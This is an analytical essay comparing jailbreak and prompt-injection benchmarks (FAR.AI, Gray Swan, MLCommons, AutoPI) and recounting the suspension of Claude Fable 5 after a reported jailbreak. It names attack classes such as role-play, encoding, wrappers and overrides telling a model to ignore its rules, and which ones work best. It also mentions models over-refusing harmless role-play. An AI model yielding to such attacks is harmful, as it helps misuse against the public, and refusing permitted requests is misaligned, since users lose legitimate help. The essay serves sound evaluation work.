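*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques. Most come from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few. Twenty-three techniques embed the forbidden request in other content, such as a story. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change its form, for example by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote the public techniques instead of copying them because developers patch prompts that circulate widely.

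An attack combines one of the 23 carriers with any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. This gives over 100 million possible attacks, and the team ran 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from parts that tend to work. Both sets cover the 23 carriers about equally.

All 1,500 attacks are static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's replies, because running them for every combination and request would take too many resources. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

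The main comparison covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team also tested three older models from the same companies.

### What counted as a universal jailbreak

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half state a harmful aim more plainly. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

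To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 requests and then on all 72. This screening should drop few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, if the requests are equally hard.

The judge, a language model that scored every answer, is a bigger source of error. The team compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that many for every attack, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. It probably misses fewer for strong attacks, since hundreds of them reached the threshold on Grok 4.5. But the labelled sample contained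 real successes only from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, so the judge's miss rate on the two models that performed best is unknown.

### Random and expert-guided finds

FAR.AI reports finding 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most came from the smaller, expert-guided set.

| Model | Random attacks that worked, of 1,000 | Expert-guided attacks that worked, of 500 | Cost per find, random search |
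|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues put the expert's advantage at roughly tenfold, based on the number of finds. The expert had half as many attempts, so the advantage per attempt is larger, about 12 times on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. On each model, both kinds of attack did best in largely the same domains.

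Many of the 448 successful attacks on Grok reuse the same few techniques, so they are not 448 separate weaknesses. But an attacker needed little skill, since someone choosing attacks at random would have needed about 16 tries on average to find one that worked.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. All four blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before answering, whereas Gemini blocked none of the plain cyber or explosives requests at that stage. Filters aimed at biology may therefore explain much of the result. Such filters can't explain all resistance to attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked under 3% of the plain chemical requests before answering and still resisted every attack.

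Grok's results also show that a model's safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in others. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

F5 (2026), a security company with its own monthly index, also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security in August and Grok 4.5 lowest. FAR.AI's ranking is therefore less likely to be due to the particular toolkit it used.

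### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 and $278 are averages. Timm and colleagues divided their spending by the number of jailbreaks they found, which implies that random search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop there, so the team also estimates the cost of that shorter search:

cost = price per query × queries per attack tested × attacks tested before one works × a correction for near-duplicates.

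Much of the saving comes from screening. The attacker tries each attack on 8 requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. The team chose 103 so that an attack that passes the full test very probably works on more than 75% of requests. Suppose each query costs 2 cents, one attack in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 is universal. Leaving near-duplicates aside, testing an attack then takes 17.5 queries on average, and finding a universal one costs about $17.50. Running all 103 queries on every attack would cost about $103.

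The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimated cost of breaking a model when the working attacks are versions of one idea. This is questionable, because a random draw is as likely to hit one of ten versions of the same trick as one of ten different tricks. Variety matters more after the developer responds, because a single patch might block all ten versions.

By this second method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 in the chemical domain and $206 in cyber, the most expensive of the four domains it failed in. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead gives $24 for cyber, which makes it the cheapest domain, and calls it Grok's weakest. The choice of method can therefore reverse the ranking of domains, although, as Timm and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the ranking of the models. The announcement also claims that $58 bought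 an attack that worked in every domain tested, which can't be right, because no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

Neither calculation includes the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time or replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI presents the prices as a measure of relative difficulty, and they are much more useful for that than as an estimate of an attack's total cost.

### The bound after zero successes

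If a share p of randomly drawn attacks works, the chance that n draws all fail is

(1 − p)^n.

If about 0.3% of attacks work, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is 5%. So if all 1,000 do fail, we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for n draws is roughly 3/n.

The toolkit can produce over 100 million attacks, so even a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working attacks. The test also provides much less evidence about any one technique. Each of the 23 carriers appeared in only about 43 random attacks, so the upper limit on the success rate for a single carrier is about 7%. If one in 20 attacks using a particular carrier worked, the test would still have an 11% chance of finding none of them.

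The bound also holds only for attacks drawn in the same way. It doesn't cover techniques outside the set of 67, or a user who reads each refusal and adjusts. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the older GPT-5.5 with either set of attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute had already developed one for cyber requests in six hours, against an earlier version of the safeguards. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a Russian repost and so a second-hand source, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no finds in the main comparison.

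FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 from the same bound and did not have to spend that amount. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker has to test about 330 on average to find one that does, and the team's formula converts that number into dollars. The bound applies to the average cost, so Timm and colleagues go too far when they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. At a 0.3% success rate, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries.

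FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by over a hundredfold also depends on the formula. Screening cuts Grok's median price across the domains from $925 to $164, but FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 limit for the models with no finds whether or not the attacker screens. Comparing prices without screening seems fairer, and it puts the limit at 15 to 20 times Grok's price in the domains where Grok failed. Attack success rates give a similar answer. Random attacks worked 6.3% of the time on Grok and at most 0.3% of the time on the two strongest models, a difference of at least 21 times. For Gemini, the difference is at least six times. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were clearly harder to break with these attacks, and the true gap may well exceed a hundredfold, but the finds alone don't establish that.

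### Why the expert's attacks need their own bound

The random attacks are a sample of everything the toolkit can produce, so their success rate estimates the rate for that whole collection. The expert picked attacks because they seemed likely to work. Adding the expert's 500 failures to the 1,000 random ones would lower the limit to 3/1,500, or 0.2%, but that limit would apply to a mix of two-thirds random attacks and one-third this expert's choices, which no real attacker would use.

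The pooled success rate for Gemini is misleading. Random attacks worked 1.8% of the time and expert-guided ones 46% of the time. The pooled rate of 16.6% is far too high for a beginner and far too low for an expert, and it would have been different if FAR.AI had run more attacks of one kind.

Treating the expert's 500 attacks as independent draws from what that expert might have written gives a limit of about 0.6%. They aren't really independent, because the expert used the same favoured techniques repeatedly. If the attacks amounted to only 50 independent ideas, the limit would be about 6%. A different expert might also have favoured other techniques.

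The expert's failures may still be better evidence than the failures of the random attacks. If 0.1% of random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, a test of 1,000 would find nothing about 37% of the time, so the random result can't rule out that rate. If the expert were 12 times as successful, as on Grok, 1.2% of the expert's attacks would work, and 500 independent attempts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time. This assumes the expert has the same advantage on a well-defended model as on a weak one, which nobody has shown. A sensible report gives both zeros, states the number of attempts behind each, and explains how the tester chose the attacks.

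### A floor with a published list

Under version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered variant of the listed attacks should reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails the standard lacks defences that other developers already use, though a model that meets it may still be insecure.

The standard is therefore most useful for finding models that don't meet it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

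The comparison would need a measure of over-refusal to serve as a purchasing rule. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. When the team made the requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5 blocked all of them before generating an answer, but the test doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the same filters block.

Publishing the attacks that a model must withstand will also change what later scores mean. Timm and colleagues note that developers could use the toolkit's method to generate millions of attacks and train their safeguards on them. A floor is partly meant to encourage this, since the listed attacks are easy to find and developers ought to block them. But the next test would then draw its attacks from the same collection as the training data.

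Suppose Google trains a filter on a million combinations of the 67 techniques, and the share of random attacks that work on its next model falls from 1.8% to nearly zero. The leaderboard price might rise from $278 to over $14,200 even if a user who adapts to each refusal succeeds as often as before. This is a realistic worry because, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding one family of attacks to the training data did little to protect against the others.

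As a precaution, FAR.AI left details of the successful jailbreaks out of the public version of its report and, according to its announcement, held some attacks back. But it gave the companies an unredacted version before publication so that they could fix what it had found. That was responsible, but it means the developers know more about the test than the public does. If FAR.AI scored later models separately on the attacks it held back, readers could see whether an improvement extended beyond the attacks the companies had seen.

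FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release and to revise the standard as attacks change. The July results were out of date by December, because all four companies had released newer models by then, including Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4.

### Success within 15 attacks

Those newer models appear in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, and covers much more than jailbreaks. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, but it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control over them and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

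For prompt injection, the tracker reports how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attacks. According to iAfrica, the lowest success rates within 15 attacks were 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon. The highest was 94.3%, against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks, so the rates measure more than the effect of repeating one request.

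Stating the number of attacks makes the success rates much easier to interpret. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, and a 94.3% rate would mean about 17%. At the lower rate, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed about 14% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some tasks are harder to attack than others. The result is also more informative if each attack was adapted after the last one failed than if Gray Swan fixed all 15 in advance.

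The tracker's rates can't extend FAR.AI's ranking to newer models. FAR.AI looked for one method that a user could apply to most requests in a domain, while the tracker's rates measure whether a third party can get any of 15 attacks past an AI agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's test, and the Gemini 4 models did well on the tracker's. Google may have improved its defences, or it may be better at stopping injections than jailbreaks.

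The tracker's work on chemical and biological misuse is closer to FAR.AI's subject. iAfrica reports that safeguards in these areas weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI could hardly test that kind of attack with fixed messages.

Gray Swan also gets a regular supply of new attacks from its public competitions, which involve a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, and it builds benchmarks from the techniques they discover. New attacks make it harder for developers to train on a fixed list, but they also make scores from different months harder to compare. Gray Swan would have to rerun older models on the new attacks to show whether safeguards are improving.

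## MLCommons' benchmark and the use of taxonomies to state coverage

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, and Gray Swan builds many of its own from public competitions. Readers need a common list of attack classes to tell whether the two tested the same weaknesses. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to provide one for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it published a taxonomy without any test scores. MLCommons (2026) argued that organisations with informal collections of attacks each test a different set, so they find it hard to justify their coverage claims to auditors. In October it released Jailbreak Benchmark 1.0, which uses the taxonomy to select attacks and report results.

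### Four families, eight categories, seventeen leaves

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks in a tree. Four families split into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the narrowest classes. Every split is based on how the attacker changes the prompt. The last column below gives the average share of unsafe answers in the October test, where the paper discusses it.

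| Family | Category | What the attacker does | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain | Edits spelling or wording by hand | 12.0–14.9% |
| Perturbation | Transferred | Uses edits designed to work on many prompts | 12.0–14.9% |
| Encoding abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Writes the request in a disguised form | 12.0–14.9% |
| Encoding abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Puts the request inside a structured format | 32.8% |
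| Overt carriers | Direct override | Tells the model to ignore its rules | 12.0–14.9% |
| Overt carriers | Role-play and templates | Gives the model a character or script | 35.7% |
| Composition and ordering | Content framing and deception | Surrounds the request with harmless context | No result |
| Composition and ordering | Fragment assembly | Has the model join pieces of the request | Not discussed |

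The leaves divide these categories further. Plain perturbation, for instance, has one leaf for changes to individual characters and another for changes to words and phrases.

Each attack goes into only one leaf of the taxonomy, according to its main mechanism. Suppose a student asks the school's AI tutor to play an examiner and misspells one word of the request. If the persona gets the request past the restriction and the misspelling hardly matters, the attack counts as role-play. Without this rule, a tester could count one prompt in three categories and claim wide coverage from few attacks. The rule also lets testers calculate a success rate for each leaf without counting any prompt twice. But somebody has to decide which part of an attack matters most, so the definitions include cues that a labeller can see in the prompt.

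The group built the taxonomy tree by searching for attacks published between 2015 and 2025, sorting them into a draft, and revising the draft until each attack had one place. The tree therefore fits the attacks the group collected, but it may not have a place for unpublished ones.

The tree also covers only what a user can do in a single English message. It leaves out gradual escalation, which takes several messages, and includes splitting only when the user sends all the pieces at once. It also excludes attacks that switch languages, although MLCommons included some in version 0.5, the benchmark's first release.

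### The Resilience Gap

The benchmark sends every harmful request to a model in its plain form and again inside an attack. The first result is the baseline, and the drop between the two is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = non-violating rate at baseline − non-violating rate under attack.

If a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of plain requests and 60% of attacks, its gap is 20 percentage points. Measuring the baseline on plain requests shows how much of the failure rate is due to the attacks, which an attack success rate alone can't show.

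A judge made up of several language models decides which answers are violations. It gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the answer treats the harm as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most subjects, a 2 on either scale is a violation. An answer that condones a crime can therefore be a violation even if it doesn't explain how to commit the crime, whereas Anthropic's bounties counted only detailed answers.

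The test used 264 requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. To choose them, the team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept those that got unsafe answers from at least two. Among these, it favoured prompts that most models handled safely, which left room for the attacks to make a difference. Two reviewers then picked requests that were short, clear and easy to put inside an attack. Because the prompts were selected this way, the results don't show how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

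The team tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. It selected them by number of downloads, with no more than one per company in each size group. It left out closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing, so the results don't cover the main models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The team created its twelve attacks by tuning the settings of existing methods on three models. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight tested, and one attack used it to write prompts. The team noticed the second overlap only after running the test, and acknowledges that this overlap may have made Qwen's gap too large.

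Across the eleven attacks that the team analysed, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Few of the models had a gap close to that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have a mean gap of about −0.5 points. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the size groups as preliminary, which is wise because the smaller group has only three models and the result for one of them may be inflated.

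In version 0.5, the gap was 19.8 points, and MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models tested did as well under attack as at baseline. The team changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the fall to 7.57 points isn't evidence that models have become safer.

### Why hazards and attacks need separate axes

MLCommons classifies kinds of harm, which it calls hazards, separately from attacks. Eight categories of attack and eleven hazards make 88 combinations, and a model can be strong against one and weak against another. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 similarly withstood attacks in biology but failed in every other domain.

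A low baseline for a hazard can mislead, because the rate of unsafe answers may be much higher under attack. When the team made its requests plainly, 1.56% of answers about violent crime were unsafe, compared with 20.31% of answers about sexual content. Under attack, the two rates were nearly equal, at 16.67% and 17.67%. The share of unsafe answers about indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85%.

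Maple and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse these subjects when they recognised them, and that the attacks hid the subject. Their explanation fits the pattern, but the baseline counts are small. Each hazard has 192 baseline answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is three unsafe answers, and three more would have doubled the rate.

### Models that did better under attack

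Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests, so their gaps were negative. Maple and colleagues suggest that the model may not have understood the disguised request, may have answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode, or may have recognised the attack and refused, perhaps because of the prompt's appearance rather than its content.

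A model that can't read an encoded request may become vulnerable when its developer makes it more capable, while one that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak will also refuse harmless role-play, such as a history pupil asking it to play a Roman senator. Putting harmless requests inside the same attacks would help testers distinguish the two. If the model answers correctly, it can read the disguised request, and if it refuses, it is probably reacting to the request's form rather than its content. MLCommons says it may test these two kinds of refusal separately in future.

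A negative gap also doesn't mean that the attacks failed. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests. Ten attacks each succeed 5% of the time, and an eleventh succeeds 50% of the time. The average under attack is 9.1%, so the gap is −0.9 points and the model appears safer under attack. But a user who knows the eleventh attack can get an unsafe answer half the time.

The Resilience Gap averages over attacks, but worst-case robustness depends on the most effective attack. In the published results, role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the overall average. Even this figure probably understates what a well-informed user could do, because it averages over models. If one model is weakest against role-play and another against wrappers, a user who knows this will do better than one who uses role-play on both.

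The gap can also miss changes in which requests succeed. If a model answers 20 requests unsafely at baseline and a different 20 under attack, the gap is zero, even though the attack drew unsafe answers to 20 requests the model had refused. Because the team sent the same requests in both conditions, it could also report the share of requests that the model refused at baseline but answered under attack.

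### A judge with impossible error rates

The team checked the judge against human labels on 859 answers. It marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Maple and colleagues say they tuned the judge to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to produce more false alarms.

The judge's 37.9% false positive rate can't apply to the benchmark itself. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of any set, even one with no unsafe answers, but this judge flagged only 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were presumably much harder to judge than those in the main test. They came from only 15 seed prompts, and none came from two attacks that the team added later. So the published error rates can't be used to correct the results, and the judge's accuracy on the main test is unknown.

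The human labels are uncertain. Nine people labelled the same 40 answers and agreed closely on whether each was a violation (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on the two underlying scores (0.54 and 0.63). A single person labelled the other 819 answers.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another. Relative grades cancel an error that affects every model equally, but not one that depends on how an answer looks, which attacks change. Suppose a model is truly unsafe 10% of the time both with and without attacks. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers to plain requests and 9% of safe answers to attacks, it will report unsafe rates of 10.9% and 18.1%. That 7.2-point gap would be almost as large as the benchmark's, but would come entirely from the judge's errors. A judge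 that overlooked unsafe answers when they were encoded would make the gap too small.

### Eight categories attempted, seven analysed

Maple and colleagues left one of their twelve attacks out of the analysis because the judge couldn't handle the answers properly. It was their only attack for content framing and deception, so that category has no result. They disclose this, but a reader who sees only the phrase "category-level coverage" could easily assume that all eight categories have results.

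| | In the taxonomy | Attempted | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | – | 12 | 11 |
| Categories | 8 | 8 | At most 7 |
| Leaves | 17 | At most 12 | At most 11 |

Under the one-leaf rule, the twelve attacks can cover at most twelve leaves, so at least six leaves have no result. More may lack one if some attacks share a leaf.

The missing category, content framing, could well matter. Role-play and wrappers were the most effective attacks tested, and Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed more often when they make the request seem legitimate or give the model a structured format to fill in. Content framing, like role-play, can make a request seem legitimate. If it is as effective as role-play, the benchmark has left out one of the models' weakest points, and the average under attack is too low.

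The test also had no adaptive attacker. Some of the twelve methods revise a prompt over many attempts, but they did this against other models before the test began. Each tested model then received single messages with no follow-up. Such a test would have missed nearly every success in the contests run by Jain and colleagues, where attackers could learn from earlier rounds. The October results are best read as the success rates of eleven known, single-message attacks on models without the filters that a commercial service might add.

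### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

A benchmark that publishes its attacks makes its results easy to check. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, requires researchers to release their jailbreak prompts when they submit results. But anyone can misuse those prompts, and developers can train a model to refuse them without making it more resistant to other attacks. Developers can also tune a model to score well with a judge whose design is public. Withholding everything prevents these problems, but then readers have to trust the tester.

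MLCommons divides its material as follows:

| Public | Available only to approved reviewers |
|---|---|
| The taxonomy and its placement rules | Which attacks it used within each category |
| Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Results by hazard, pooled across models | The attack prompts and code |
| Results by attack category, pooled across models | Individual answers and human labels |
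| The scoring rules and the judge's measured errors | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

MLCommons treats every decision to publish as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm that could follow. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse, so it plans to publish them once it can give margins of error.

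Those margins are also why it currently withholds each model's results by hazard and attack category. That's reasonable given how the judge performs, but these are the figures that someone choosing a model needs most. A company that expects users to try role-play can't find out which of the eight models resists it best, and nobody outside the review process can calculate a model's worst category.

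MLCommons could safely name the leaves it tested, because the taxonomy is already public and the names would give attackers very little. Readers could then replace "at most 11" with an exact number and see which leaves are missing. Developers might concentrate on the named leaves, but there are few enough leaves that they should be defending against all of them anyway.

Secrecy also depends on where the tests run, because sending prompts to a developer's own servers could reveal them to the developer. MLCommons tested open-weight models partly because it could control who kept the data, and it may find that control harder to maintain when it adds closed models. The seed prompts are less well protected, since they come from a public practice set that developers may have trained on. MLCommons intends to take future seed prompts from a private set.

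MLCommons reserves its complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, so the value of controlled access depends on who reviews the records. The reviews so far have included a check of the attack code by one of its member organisations. A review by someone outside the consortium would give readers more reason to trust the parts they can't see.

### Coverage as a score

MLCommons uses coverage to mean the classes that a tester tried. Damianakis and Psounis use the word for the classes in which an attack worked:

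technique coverage = classes with at least one successful attack ÷ all classes in the taxonomy.

Their work concerns prompt injection. The method would work for jailbreaks too, but the numbers below don't apply to them.

Damianakis and Psounis take their classes of injection from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that divides injections by which part of the model's decision they interfere with. For example, some affect whether the model can tell who wrote a piece of text, and others affect its reasons for complying. PIAtlas has six classes, which contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis calculate coverage at all three levels.

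The AutoPI program writes an injection for every sub-technique in each scenario, then uses feedback from a judge to rework the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, it succeeded in all six classes and with over 90% of the techniques, while no competing program exceeded 65%.

A tester needs this kind of sweep because a search optimized only for success tends to repeat the same attacks. Damianakis and Psounis report that two of the seven strategies in the attack program PIMiner supplied about 80% of the examples it learned from. OpenAI's attack model, GPT-Red, converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Measuring how different the attacks look doesn't solve the problem, since a program can reword the same trick and appear to have found a new one.

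Success and variety can point in opposite directions. ASPIRE, another red-teaming system for prompt injection, compared a search that kept improving attacks that worked with one that kept looking for new ones. Damianakis and Psounis give its results:

| Search | Attack success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Improves what works | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looks for new attacks | 40.0% | 81 |

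The search with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. A vulnerability here is a combination of method, environment and consequence, so 81 vulnerabilities don't mean 81 attack classes.

ASPIRE's tests of defences are even more relevant to patching. MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. All three were also among the twelve retested defences. PIGuard reduced the attacks' success rate most, but none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

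### Classes tried and classes broken

Coverage in the AutoPI sense measures the attack and the defence together. A low score may mean that the defence is strong or that the search was weak. Suppose three testers examine the school's tutor using a taxonomy with six classes:

| Tester | Classes tried | Attempts per class | Classes broken | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
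| B | 2 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
| C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Testers A and B get the same score, but A has good evidence that the tutor resists four classes, while B has no evidence about them. Tester C has the lowest score and could claim to have tried everything, but if a class worked 40% of the time, five independent attempts would still all fail about 8% of the time. After 200 failures, a success rate above 1.5% would be unlikely.

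A report should give the classes tried, the classes broken and the number of attempts in each. AutoPI tries every sub-technique by design, so its low scores are easier to interpret than those of a program that chooses its own attacks. A low score may still mean that AutoPI wrote poor injections for that technique.

Requiring only one success per class can also inflate measured coverage, because a single mistake by the judge is enough to mark a class as broken. Some tests of agents avoid this by having a program check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Jailbreak tests usually rely on a judge, so a person should confirm at least one success in every class reported as broken, which is much less work than checking every answer.

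In MLCommons' results, four categories produced unsafe answers between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. Many of those answers probably came from requests that the model would have answered without an attack. A category should count as broken only if an attack gets an unsafe answer to a request that the model refuses when asked plainly.

Coverage scores also depend on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on language models into 507 leaves, while MLCommons uses seventeen for a narrower subject. Twelve attacks can cover most of seventeen leaves but hardly any of 507, so a percentage means little without the list of leaves. The choice of tests also matters. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual benchmarks for agents contain only two to four of PIAtlas's six classes,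 and some classes are much more common in attacks on live defences than in those benchmarks.

### Attacks that combine classes or fit none

Real attackers often mix techniques, and a combination can succeed where each part fails. Suppose the school's tutor has a filter that blocks role-play but misses encoded text, while the model behind it refuses encoded requests unless they are part of a role-play. Either attack fails alone, but an encoded role-play gets through. A tester who tested the two classes only separately would report that the tutor had resisted both.

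The one-leaf rule handles such attacks badly. If one mechanism clearly dominates, MLCommons assigns the attack to that mechanism's leaf, and the statistics omit its other parts. If none does, MLCommons defers the attack to a later version. AutoPI also uses one sub-technique at a time.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead has a separate class for mixed attacks, which combine at least two of its three main types. This identifies attacks as mixed, but a success in that class doesn't show which combination worked. Testers could keep the main label for statistics, record the other techniques beside it, and report which pairs of classes they tried. MLCommons' eight categories give only 28 pairs, which is manageable, though seventeen leaf categories give 136.

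When MLCommons finds an attack that doesn't fit its taxonomy, it first tries to sharpen its definitions. If that doesn't help, it works out what is new about the attack, looks for others that use the same mechanism, and adds a branch if that makes the taxonomy clearer. It adds new leaves without moving old attacks, so that results from different years remain comparable. Until it adds a branch, testers should list the attack as unclassified, because forcing it into the nearest leaf would hide the gap in the taxonomy.

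Testers can't rely on a program that works through a taxonomy to find such attacks, so they also need people who are free to ignore the taxonomy. Giarrusso and colleagues refined their seven families with a red-team challenge that produced multi-turn conversations, which MLCommons' taxonomy excludes. People leave gaps too, and Giarrusso and colleagues plan a second challenge to collect longer conversations and cover automated attacks better. Iyer and colleagues try to anticipate unknown attacks by including 106 leaves derived from threat models, alongside 401 filled with examples from published studies.

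Adding a class to a taxonomy also changes the coverage figures for earlier tests. A test that covered all eight of MLCommons' classes this year will have covered eight of nine if the consortium adds another. Any claim about coverage therefore needs to state the taxonomy's version as well as the number of classes.

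## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of single jailbreaks

A taxonomy helps testers describe a search, but it doesn't measure how serious a single jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one. After researchers at Amazon reported it, the government restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the public lost access to one of them for almost three weeks. Anthropic and then an industry group responded with schemes for rating jailbreaks.

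### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its safeguards had to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous abilities.

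Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took its findings to administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

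That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement under the export rules by notifying a single company. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

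On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the letter.

### Could other models do the same?

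Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, it called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. In tests it had run by the end of June, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

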